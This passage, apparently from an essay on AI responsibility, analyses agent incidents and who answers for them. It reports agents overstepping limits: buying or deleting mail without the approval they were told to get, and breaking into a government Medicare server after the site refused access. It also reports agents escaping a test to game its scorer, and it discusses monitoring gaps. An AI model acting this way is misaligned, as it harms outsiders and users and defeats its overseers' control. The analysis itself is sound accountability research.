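With her expertise in AI safety, Yue surely knew better than most users that language models can fail to follow instructions. But she apparently did not know which instructions OpenClaw would retain or how to stop it from her phone. It is fair to expect more of her because she could have found out with less effort than most users. Her expertise therefore supports the finding that she was in a position to understand the risk, but not that she did.

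Kamal Ahmed, an editor at Fortune, asked what hope there was for everybody else if even Yue had trouble (Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). His worry is partly misplaced, since a hobbyist who had read the relevant page of the manual would have known more about the danger than she did. But people install assistants like this to save time, and few will study how the software stores its instructions. OpenClaw's website said in its first sentence that the software "Clears your inbox", so its developers should have expected people to connect it to real mail.

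Crawford used the term "accountability laundering" for companies that blame the algorithm. Neither OpenAI nor Yue made that excuse. VelvetShark placed the fault mainly with the user, arguing that compaction is normal and that the failure lies in workflows that depend on rules given only in chat. That is sound advice, but it leaves out the developers' choice to treat an instruction such as "wait for my approval" like any other old message. VelvetShark's better point is that "Prompts aren't enforcement". This also applies to the agent's own remedy, which was to write a rule into its memory file to show a plan and get approval first. That rule should survive compaction, but it is still only an instruction, like Lemkin's freeze.

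The scores below, on the same illustrative scale as before, rest on public evidence and involve a good deal of judgment.

| Person | Knowledge | Accountability | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety lead for Operator | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fowler | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenClaw's maintainers | 3 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Yue | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Accountability is hard to score for Fowler and Yue because each was also the main victim. Fowler risked only his own money. Yue's mail included other people's messages, and she could expect colleagues and the public to judge how a director of alignment uses an agent. OpenClaw's maintainers give their software away and have no contract with its users, so they have less reason to expect blame, although the offer on the website gives them more.

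### The four answers

In the Operator case, Fowler's reasons were almost certainly the most directly relevant to the purchase. He wanted to know the cheapest price and decide for himself whether to pay it. OpenAI's rule that the agent should ask first existed to protect that choice.

The agent followed his interest in eggs and, to some extent, in a low price, but it went against his wish to decide for himself and against OpenAI's rule. Confidence in this judgment is high because OpenAI said its safeguards had failed. It is less clear whether the agent disregarded the rule or misread the checkout page.

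OpenAI's safety staff knew from their own tests that Operator would sometimes act without asking. Fowler could have found this in the system card, but an ordinary customer had little reason to look there.

The same staff could see that customers would hold OpenAI responsible, because the company had publicly promised to ask for confirmation before placing orders. Tracing succeeds through them with high confidence, although the individual can be identified only by role.

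In Yue's case, the reasons that mattered were that she wanted suggestions about old mail and wanted to approve any deletion. Her correspondents had a smaller interest in her keeping their messages. This answer is also close to certain.

The agent tried to tidy the inbox, going against both her instruction to wait and her later messages telling it to stop. Compaction probably removed the first instruction. It is less certain why the agent didn't follow the later messages, because that depends on how the software handled them.

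OpenClaw's maintainers knew that instructions given only in chat could disappear. Yue could have learned this from their documentation. Even without knowing it, she could have prevented the deletions by giving the agent read-only access.

Yue could also see that others would judge how she used the agent, so we can say with moderate confidence that tracing succeeds through her. It may also succeed through the maintainers, depending on how much responsibility people take on when they give away an agent and advertise it for use on real inboxes.

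## Agents run by the companies that built them

Fowler and Yue depended on what other people had published about their agents. A company that trains a model, builds an agent around it and sets the agent to work can ask its own staff. That one organisation should then have all the knowledge that tracing requires and the authority to act on it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, a case that shows how far that advantage goes. The case also differs from the earlier ones in who was harmed, since OpenAI lost no data of its own and the people who ran the website had never used the agent.

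### A question about skin medicines

Services Australia is the government agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service is a separate website where researchers look up aggregate figures. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent found a weakness in that site and opened files that were not public.

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length. The company had been training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that ran without the full safeguards of its public products. It gives its models research questions on many subjects to teach them to find and interpret published information. The question in this case was how much the government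 spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

The agent had trouble finding the spending figure. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare site, where it found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings, listed files on the server and created a small test file there. OpenAI says the agent was looking for the spending figure throughout.

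OpenAI was the model developer, provider and deployer, and also the user, insofar as there was one. The question came from a large collection, and probably nobody at the company wanted to know the answer. Crane and Grigorev each needed a job done, but here the only person behind the request was whoever had assembled or approved the collection.

OpenAI has not publicly named anyone who was supervising the agent, and probably nobody was watching it. In its statement, the company said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). Both remarks imply that no alarm reached a person in June. It was four to five in the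 morning in Sydney but late morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its security team, so the time of day was not the problem.

### How the facts came out

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI then began searching its records of earlier training and evaluation, and found the Medicare breach. Much of what outsiders know about the next few weeks comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

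| Date in 2026 | Event | Who had learned of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the site | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | The security team |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | Nobody new |
| 11 September | Services Australia checks the inbox | The agency's security staff |
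| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | More agency executives and Australia's signals intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The responsible minister's staff pass the news on | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

OpenAI first wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and the agency repeated this in a briefing for the minister on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It may have learned more by then, or its staff may have used "credentials" differently, but the minister's briefing was wrong on a point that matters to anyone securing a server.

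Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, had a similar experience. When the government announced the breach, he said the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and that a New South Wales crime statistics site had returned configuration details and logs to its model. By the October hearing, the number of Australian government sites with such incidents had risen to at least five.

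Nearly all of these facts come from the company that would have to answer for them. Services Australia did search its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported, and a reconstruction needs that sort of independent evidence. But in November the government published only the recommendations of its review and held back the full report, so the public can't compare the two sets of records.

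### A refusal is also a reason

Albanese said that the site had put up "blocks" that were telling the agent "no". Marles likened the agent's next actions to scaling a fence. If they are right, the agent received a readable signal that the site's owners wanted to keep certain files private. Most outsiders could not expect to get such a signal to an agent.

Under the tracking test, a change in behaviour counts as tracking only if it goes in the direction that the reason supports. The agent's behaviour did depend on the site's refusal, since it would presumably have taken the spending figure and finished if the site had supplied it. But the refusal was a reason to stop, or to report that the figure was not public, and the agent switched to a more intrusive method. A careless investigator might see that the refusal changed the agent's behaviour and wrongly count this as responsiveness to the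 owners' reasons.

The refusals are open to some doubt. Albanese described them second-hand, and the server's reply could have been an ordinary error message that didn't mention permission. The site also let anyone send it instructions without a password, so an agent that treated whatever it could reach as public might have gone ahead without overriding anything. That explanation fits badly with the agent's earlier failure at the Institute of Health and Welfare, where OpenAI itself refers to attempts to bypass access controls. It also doesn't explain why a search for a published statistic would involve writing a file to a stranger's server.

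OpenAI could settle much of this by rerunning the agent on three offline versions of the site. One would supply the figure, one would return a plain error, and one would state that the figure is not public. If the agent broke in as often after being told the figure is not public as after the error, refusals don't restrain it. Only OpenAI can run this test, because nobody else has the model.

The agent also went against OpenAI's reasons for the limit. OpenAI wanted models that answer from published statistics, and a figure taken from internal files would have been useless as practice for that. It is less clear whether the agent's instructions included the limit. OpenAI says what its models are "supposed" to do, which could describe either a written rule or an assumption among its staff. If staff only assumed the limit, the agent was never told about it, as in the shortened contexts discussed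 earlier, but if it was a rule in the instructions, the agent broke it.

A model under training or evaluation also works for a score, which can lead to incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were taking a test of cyber skills when they left their test environment and broke into the company's systems. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by finding out how the test's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. Whoever wrote the scoring rule wanted to measure a skill and chose a score that usually goes with it, much as snow usually went with wolves in the photographs. When an agent pursues the score in a way that no longer reflects the skill, no person's reasons call for what it does.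 The case is therefore a failure of tracking, but it can still be traced to the people who chose the rule and decided what the agents could reach during the test.

The Medicare agent may have been in a similar position. If OpenAI rewarded a correct figure without checking how the agent had obtained it, breaking in was one way to earn the reward, and repeated training on that reward would make the behaviour more likely. If OpenAI rewarded only answers from published sources, breaking in would not have earned a reward. The scoring instructions for that question would therefore be among the most useful records in the case.

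### Knowledge spread across a company

Several facts about the set-up made the break-in possible. The model lacked its full safeguards, it had live access to the internet, some of its questions might have no public answer, and nobody would get an alert if it went too far. OpenAI has not said who knew what, so any account of this is conjecture. Those who prepared the model surely knew about the safeguards. Those who ran the research environment knew about the internet access and probably about the missing alarm, and those who assembled the questions could have guessed that some had no public answer. If this is roughly right, the company as a whole had all the information it needed, though perhaps no single employee did.

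OpenAI's logs held evidence of the break-in from the start, but no person learned anything from them until August, so they made no difference to the company's control over its agents in June. By early October, the company was spending more than US$500,000 a day on having its models search some 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An alarm in June would have cost far less and reached someone who could act.

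Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition requires a human being who understands. One might count the company itself instead, since it can apologise, pay and change its rules, as OpenAI has partly done. But there is a practical reason to require a person, because when the relevant facts are spread across separate teams, somebody has to put them together before they can be used to prevent anything.

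Companies can give people that job, and here common ownership does help. Somebody at OpenAI decided that a model without its full safeguards would have live internet access, or allowed it. That person could have learned the other facts by asking colleagues, without a contract or trade secret getting in the way. In the PocketOS case, however, Cursor's staff could not have found out what Crane's token allowed, no matter how diligently they asked. Putting every role in one company makes the whole much easier to understand, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it.

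If nobody at OpenAI had the job of making that decision, whoever organised the research without assigning it to anyone is responsible. Taken too far, this reasoning would make the chief executive responsible for every mishap, so it has to be limited by what we can fairly expect of each role. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, could not have read the records of individual runs, but it is fair to ask whether he knew that unreleased models with reduced safeguards were working on the open internet.

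The weeks after 12 August give better evidence that knowledge was divided within the company, because the security team had recorded the breach by then. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Marles met Altman in September, before the breach became public, and that by Marles's account Altman did not mention it. Either Altman didn't know what his security team knew or he knew and kept quiet, and Kwon's testimony makes the first more plausible. Kwon said people had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. That would explain why news of a break-in at a national health agency went to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

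The Australian government had a milder form of the same problem. Services Australia's security staff rated the incident "low" in impact and worked to confirm and repair the weakness, as their job required. Nobody told the AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email arrived, when a member of the minister's staff asked whether it had been involved.

### Whether a general warning was enough

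OpenAI's staff did not know about the break-in for about eight weeks. That alone does not rule out tracing, just as a drunk driver is still responsible if she doesn't notice that she has hit someone. It does more to weaken a claim of tracking, because a system's responsiveness has to be demonstrable, and nobody could have demonstrated it for an agent whose actions no one was reviewing.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI's general awareness of risk in June was specific enough. People at AI companies know that models sometimes do unwanted things, but that knowledge is as vague as Tesla's warning to its drivers and doesn't suggest any particular precaution.

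OpenAI also knew from its tests of Operator in January 2025 that an agent trained to ask permission would sometimes go ahead without it. Its *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on an earlier model, described behaviour closer to the break-in at the health agency. When a fault made a hacking exercise impossible to solve as planned, the model got the answer through a misconfigured part of the test system. This happened inside OpenAI's own infrastructure and harmed nobody, so it doesn't prove that anyone expected the break-in. But it was a published example, nearly two years old by then, of a model finding an unauthorised way round an obstacle. Someone who had read it and knew that the new model had live internet access could have foreseen that the model might do the same to systems outside OpenAI.

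The precautions were also ordinary. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, supplied the models with stored copies of web pages, and added alarms. As with Replit's separate databases, these later fixes are mainly evidence that the precautions were feasible. Here, feasibility is most of what has to be shown, because a model can presumably practise reading statistics just as well on stored pages.

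In OpenAI's defence, the behaviour may have been too rare to show up in a reasonable trial. Its review covered "billions" of runs, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. If there were two billion runs and each of 100 organisations had one incident, the rate would be one in twenty million. This estimate is rough because many runs may have had no internet access and the review was still going on. A trial of a few thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly miss a fault that rare.

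A company that runs billions of sessions should expect to see one-in-twenty-million events. Testers can also make such events more likely by building the obstacle into the trial, for instance with a mock website that refuses the agent's request. OpenAI had the staff and equipment to do this before June.

Anthropic told the October hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia. This doesn't show that its agents are safer, because they have broken into other organisations' systems, and both companies' findings come from searching their own records.

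In November, Australia's minister for home affairs, Tony Burke, gave the government's view that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Someone who knows a gun is loaded has to take care with it, even if they can't predict when it will go off. The comparison works for the people who chose the model's safeguards and its internet access, but less well for an employee who wrote a question about skin medicines and had no reason to think it could lead to a break-in.

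### Outsiders who had instructed no one

Services Australia could control only the security of its own website. Unlike the users in the earlier cases, it couldn't set the agent's permissions, refuse an approval prompt, shut the agent down or read up on the model, which OpenAI had never released.

That website was weak. Kwon told the hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their sites. The government seems to agree about this site, since the minister asked for the data to move to a newer platform. Services Australia owes the Australian public an explanation for the hole in its server, but it doesn't owe anyone an explanation for what OpenAI's agent did with it. It doesn't belong in the chain of people here, although Railway was in the chain at PocketOS partly because of a weakness in its system. Railway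 had sold its service to Crane and was encouraging customers to connect agents to it, while Services Australia had published statistics for people to read and had no dealings with OpenAI over the agent.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. Still, researchers could not use the site from the evening of 15 September, the agency's security staff worked through the night, and officials in several departments spent weeks on the aftermath. Crane and Yue had accepted a risk in exchange for a benefit when they chose to use an agent, but none of these people had.

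Who bears the harm also matters for tracing. In the earlier deletions, the deployer who could have made a backup was among those who lost the data. The people at OpenAI who could have restricted the agent's access had nothing of their own on the Medicare server. People have less motive to prevent harm to strangers, and less still if the strangers are unlikely to find out. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

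The tracing condition can therefore be met in secret. Somebody at OpenAI could have understood the agent and seen that other people might legitimately blame them, while those people didn't know anything had happened. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the breach, since The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that notification was still voluntary, but it deserves less because of the delay. Its security team knew from 12 August of a weakness in a government server that any intruder could have used, and the site stayed online for another 34 days. Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he accepted that it should have passed on partial information. Judging who controlled the delay, unlike the break-in, requires no theory of autonomous systems, because people who knew the facts decided when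 to report them.

Days before that email, OpenAI was already being criticised over another group of outsiders. Its agents had hijacked a German wiki, and Reuters had reported the incident before the company discussed it in public. OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour during training and evaluation, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Fortune (2026) confirmed that no US law required disclosure, although the European Union's AI Act gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents with the most powerful models, and two days to report the worst. So OpenAI's staff had some reason to be unsure whom to tell and when, but no comparable reason to doubt that a website's owner would blame them for a break-in.

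According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Altman declined to appear at the hearing and sent Kwon, who told the committee that the response was "not good enough". OpenAI has apologized, but neither Kwon, who could answer for the company's policy, nor anyone else has publicly identified who approved the model's access to the internet.

### The four answers

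Services Australia's reasons bore most directly on the break-in. It wanted strangers to be able to read its published figures but stay out of its server. Patients wanted anything connected with Medicare to be secure, even though the agent apparently reached none of their records. OpenAI wanted to train a model that could research public information, and it had a duty not to let that model intrude on others. These are almost certainly the reasons that mattered, and they would have mattered even if Services Australia had never put up a block, because the law and OpenAI's own duties give weight to its wishes.

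The agent followed the literal question about spending on skin medicines, against the wishes of Services Australia, which wanted to keep it out, and OpenAI, which wanted answers from published sources. Confidence in this is high because both sides agree on it. It is uncertain whether the agent was told to use only public sources, how plainly the site denied it access, and whether a scoring rule favoured continuing.

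Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the act until August. But before June, the people who ran the research environment could have known that a model with reduced safeguards and live internet access might force its way past an obstacle, because the company had published an example of such behaviour and could have tested for it. This judgement is fairly confident for OpenAI's staff as a group but only moderately so for any one of them, since the relevant facts may have been spread across several teams. Services Australia could have known that its site was weak, but it could not have known that this agent was coming.

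Whoever approved that combination of model and internet access could also see that the owners of outside websites would hold them to account for a break-in. On the illustrative scale, this person would score 2 for knowledge and 2 for accountability, so tracing probably succeeds, with moderate confidence. We can describe the person's role, but OpenAI has not named them. If no one at the company approved the arrangement, tracing would have to run through the managers who assigned no one to make that decision, and the case for it would be weaker.

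## From a finding on control to blame, liability and repair

If somebody at OpenAI approved the Medicare agent's access to the internet, that person was probably in a position to answer for the break-in. That alone doesn't show that the person deserves blame or that OpenAI owes Services Australia money.

Someone who passes the tracing test is a candidate for blame. To be blameworthy, she must also have done something wrong without a justification, such as a more urgent duty, or an excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't her fault. A tracking failure means a system acted against somebody's reasons, but that sometimes happens to careful people too. Somebody who did nothing wrong may still have a duty to prevent another failure.

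### Four kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" covers several things, which can be absent separately and for different reasons.

| Kind | What it involves | How AI can open a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, given intention, knowledge or control | Systems are harder to predict, so more people have a genuine excuse |
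| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons to other people | Users can't make sense of the system they relied on |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their actions to a forum that can question and judge them | Decisions move to technical experts and private firms that the public can't question |
| Active responsibility | Preventing harm and promoting shared goals | People don't see the duty as theirs, or lack the ability or motive to fulfil it |

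After the Medicare break-in, all four kinds of responsibility were in doubt. Nobody can assess culpability while the person who approved the internet access is unidentified, and nobody has publicly given that person's reasons. Services Australia had to account to parliament for an intrusion it knew about mainly from OpenAI, which is a gap in public accountability. OpenAI's staff treated the breach as a technical matter and apparently didn't think they had a duty to notify the government promptly, which is a gap in active responsibility. Anthropic's testers had a different gap in active responsibility, since they presumably knew that approving a command meant checking it, but few caught the dangerous one.

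Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "solutionism", which is closing one gap and assuming the rest have closed too. A compensation fund could pay every rental firm that PocketOS let down without giving anyone at Railway a reason to delay deletions. Better explanations of a model's behaviour would not help OpenAI if no one there had the job of reading them.

### Whether some harms leave a real gap

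Andreas Matthias started this debate in 2004. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that machines which learn from their surroundings act in ways their makers and operators can't predict. For a growing class of actions, he wrote, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" (quoted in Khomkhunsorn 2025, *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*). He concluded that society must either do without such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

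With AI agents, the argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced gaps in culpability long before AI, because many people each contributed a little. At PocketOS, Anthropic's staff couldn't know what tools the model would be given, Cursor's staff couldn't know what the token allowed, and Crane didn't know that the token could delete a volume. They may all have been honestly unaware, and each additional supplier can bring another excuse.

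But the excuses don't cover everything that went wrong. Crane's ignorance about the token doesn't excuse his three-month-old backup, and Railway's engineers knew how their own API worked. In each incident with a fairly complete record, someone in an identifiable role could probably have prevented the harm. That doesn't show that real gaps are rare, because incidents tend to become news when an obvious safeguard was missing, which makes it easy to find someone who should have supplied it. A real gap would look more like an accident at a well-run company with tested backups, and few reporters would hear about it.

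Some philosophers accept that responsibility gaps exist but deny that they are a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI with bridges, which occasionally collapse despite reasonable precautions. Society tolerates this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as they can and have not exposed anyone to it unfairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, since engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges but nobody knows whether AI can have them. Their reply is weaker for database deletions, because programmers were separating test systems from live ones and keeping backups long before agents arrived. Standards for training models on the open internet are much less settled, so the reply is more convincing for the Medicare agent.

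Others deny that technology creates a gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, disagrees with both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume it exists. He argues that people's practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks believers in the gap to specify when it occurs and why it would matter. The PocketOS case gives some support to his doubt about why it would matter, since customers most needed their bookings on Saturday morning, whether or not anyone deserved punishment.

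Khomkhunsorn defends a similar position, distinguishing full and direct control over an act, which is enough for responsibility, from partial or indirect control, which can also be enough. On this view, harm is blameless only if nobody intended it, nobody was negligent or reckless, and it was an accident beyond anyone's control. This fits the DataTalks.Club case, where Grigorev understood a command but let it run without checking its target, and we don't need a new theory of responsibility to call that careless.

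The argument is less convincing where people lacked knowledge rather than control. Khomkhunsorn sets knowledge aside, arguing that anyone who deploys self-driving cars or autonomous weapons can foresee the danger to life. But an agent that looks up spending on skin medicines doesn't seem dangerous in that way, and the disputes over the token and the lost instruction are largely about what Crane and Yue could have known. Khomkhunsorn also finds more serious gaps in accountability and active responsibility, because people who rely on automation tend to stop seeing its results as their own.

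Part of the disagreement is older than AI. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to a dispute about the importance of attitudes such as resentment to responsibility. Someone who thinks responsibility mostly concerns whom it is right to resent will probably find more responsibility gaps than someone who thinks it mostly concerns who owes an explanation.

### Risk that was too high from the start

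Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define such a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they reason, there is a reason to blame someone. But nobody can have a reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

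The reasoning is valid, but it works only against a gap defined in this way. Matthias could drop the claim that blame is fitting and say that serious harm occurred, people reasonably wanted someone to be responsible, and nobody had enough control. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people think they see gaps. Sometimes a harm was nobody's fault. At other times the fault lies with "enablers", such as designers, manufacturers and regulators, who made their mistakes long before the harm and far from it. People also wrongly assume that there must be as much blame to assign as if a human had done the same thing. A contractor who deleted PocketOS's database with a token found in an unrelated file would deserve a lot of blame. But a system without moral agency is more like a small child, and when a small child breaks something, the adults need not share all the blame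 an adult would have deserved for breaking it.

One proposal is to look for control gaps. A control gap exists when a system or person has less control than morality requires, so that others face an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has a control gap even if she gets home without hitting anyone, while a sober, attentive driver does not have one even if she hits someone because the sun dazzled her.

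The Replit case shows the advantage of this view. Until Replit separated its databases, its agent could write to the live data of its customers' apps, and about 100,000 apps were running in production. If the risk was unacceptable for Lemkin, it was presumably unacceptable for many other customers who never lost a record. An inquiry that starts from blame would find only one incident, in which the data was recovered. The concept also handles the Railway case well, because the duty to close control gaps falls on everyone who shapes a system or the conditions in which it acts. Railway's engineers shaped those conditions, although they did not supply the agent.

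Its weakness is that someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say the limit depends on context and may be stricter for machines than for people, but they don't give a method for setting it. Operator skipped about one needed confirmation in twelve, a risk that was arguably tolerable for groceries and far too high for bank transfers. Consent also matters, since Fowler chose to try Operator, while Grigorev's students had no say in the risk he took with their work.

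Finding a control gap also doesn't show whom to ask for an explanation. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. The word "epistemic" suits the Medicare case, where somebody may well be responsible but outsiders can't find out who.

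### Answerable without being at fault

Baum and colleagues argue that agents leave too much responsibility rather than too little. They begin with the obligations that come with a role. A surgeon has to guard against harm in her operations, and the principal, their term for a person who puts an agent to work, has to guard against the harms that her role covers. They follow the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who held that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. After a mishap, then, the principal has to show that her limits and checks on the agent were good enough for her role. Whether she foresaw the particular act is not decisive.

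Being answerable means being open to a demand for reasons. The principal may reply with a justification, which denies that she did anything wrong, or with an excuse, which admits a fault but denies that she deserves blame for it. She may also say that the harm lay outside her role, deny that the agent caused it, or apologise. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what she did. Crane's claim that he had followed the vendors' recommendations is a justification, and his claim that he didn't know what the token could do is an excuse. TV4's statement that AI was not to blame for Mastiff's lost season is a denial.

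The people whose interests the limits should have protected are entitled to demand an answer, even when there is no technical explanation. The rental firms could demand one from Crane even if nobody ever learned why the agent used the token. Likewise, OpenAI couldn't refuse Services Australia an answer on the ground that the model's behaviour was hard to explain.

The difficult case is a principal who made no mistake. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for a harm only if it makes sense for them to look back and change how they decide, and only if they had an opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against what they did. If the harm was unforeseeable, they had no such opportunity, so they are not answerable for it.

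Kiener, one of the proposal's four authors, accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two senses of opportunity. One is the opportunity to notice a reason at the moment of acting. The other is an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, which counts because taking a precaution is already a way of responding to the reasons against the harm. So anyone with a duty to take precautions had an opportunity in the second sense, even if she could not have foreseen the particular event. He calls the result strict moral answerability, by analogy with legal offences that need no proof of intent or negligence.

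Suppose OpenAI had tested its model on mock websites, blocked live internet access and set alarms, and an agent had still found its way into the Medicare server. Services Australia would still be owed an explanation, as Kiener's view implies. Shoemaker could reply that this is only a duty to report what happened, and that reporting doesn't make anyone responsible for the harm. But a technician can report from the logs, while on Kiener's view the person whose role included the precautions has to explain why she chose them over others.

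Baum and colleagues go too far when they say that the principal's obligation consists entirely in setting the agent's limits, monitoring its work and refining the limits. Crane's most serious failure was not having a current backup, and Grigorev had never tested whether his would survive. Neither omission concerned the agent's instructions or permissions. A principal also has to prepare for the agent to break its limits.

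### Whole shares and fractions

If the principal and the provider both failed to take precautions, Baum and colleagues hold each of them fully answerable. One party's responsibility does not make the other's smaller. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, instead assign each party a fraction. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, with that party's decisions neutralised).

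A party's share is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. The shares add up to 1, and any remainder goes to institutions that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation but didn't.

At PocketOS, the volume would have survived the request if Crane had stored the token elsewhere or if Railway's API had delayed deletion as its website did. Both contributions are therefore close to 1. If both parties could have foreseen the harm, they have equal shares of at most one half each. If Cursor is included, on the assumption that a working guardrail would also have stopped the request, the maximum share falls to one third, even though Crane's and Railway's conduct is unchanged.

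The formula is a sensible way to divide a bill but a bad way to decide how much of an explanation each party owes, because the rental firms need a full account from each of them. It also doesn't determine how much responsibility falls to institutions, because it fixes only the ratio between Crane's share and Railway's. If their shares are equal, for example, each could bear half, leaving nothing to institutions, or each could bear a tenth, leaving institutions with the other 80%.

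### Sorting the incidents

Baum and colleagues describe four "constellations", or types of case, according to what went wrong and who has to answer for it.

| Constellation | Who answers | Incidents that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| The principal acted reasonably and harm happened anyway | The principal, without blame | None clearly |
| The principal was negligent in setting limits, inspecting or revising | The principal, possibly with blame | DataTalks.Club |
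| The technology failed to carry out reasonable limits | The provider | Replit, Operator, OpenClaw |
| Several agents or several principals were involved | Left open | Hugging Face |

These placements depend on which facts one emphasizes. Lemkin's freeze was reasonable and Replit's software didn't enforce it, so Replit must answer as the provider, but Lemkin was also careless about backups. Fowler's case comes closest to the blameless type because his request was modest and he could expect to be asked for confirmation. But he was the only person harmed, so he owed nobody else an answer, and OpenAI's safeguard had failed.

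In a technological failure, a limit may not reach the agent in a usable form, as probably happened to Yue's instruction to wait, or it may not constrain the agent at runtime, as very likely happened with Operator's rule to ask before buying. The provider is accountable in both cases, but its engineers have different things to fix.

Two incidents don't fit the scheme. At PocketOS, Railway's API turned a mistaken request into an immediate loss, but Railway was neither the agent's principal nor its provider. In the Medicare case, the principal was a company, and Baum and colleagues restrict their account to a single human principal. They acknowledge that extending it will take more work, but the limit is serious because many consequential agents work for companies.

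They also discuss oversight that exists only on paper. A company can write detailed limits, schedule reviews and keep tidy records without changing what the agent does. Strict answerability still applies to such a company, because these formalities don't discharge its obligation. Answerability helps after a harm but does little to prevent one. Real oversight also takes time, and people like Fowler and Yue use assistants to save time. Baum and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent yet if it can't be overseen properly, and they think present systems generally fall short.

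### The law in December 2026

Legal liability determines who has to pay. Some kinds of liability do not require anyone to have been at fault, and a person may deserve blame but owe nothing.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the 2024 ruling on a chatbot's wrong answer about fares, is the closest thing to a precedent for an agent's mishap. The airline in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a British Columbia tribunal that hears small claims rejected this. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the case was about incorrect information, whereas the agents in the later incidents deleted or bought things themselves.

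California has since enacted a similar rule. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else, such as the plaintiff, was partly at fault.

If a rental firm sued Crane's company, PocketOS, in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. Cursor could not use that defence against Crane either, but it could point to his stored token and missing backup. Railway's position is less clear. Its chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI", and its lawyers could argue that the ban on this defence does not apply to Railway because it neither built nor ran the agent.

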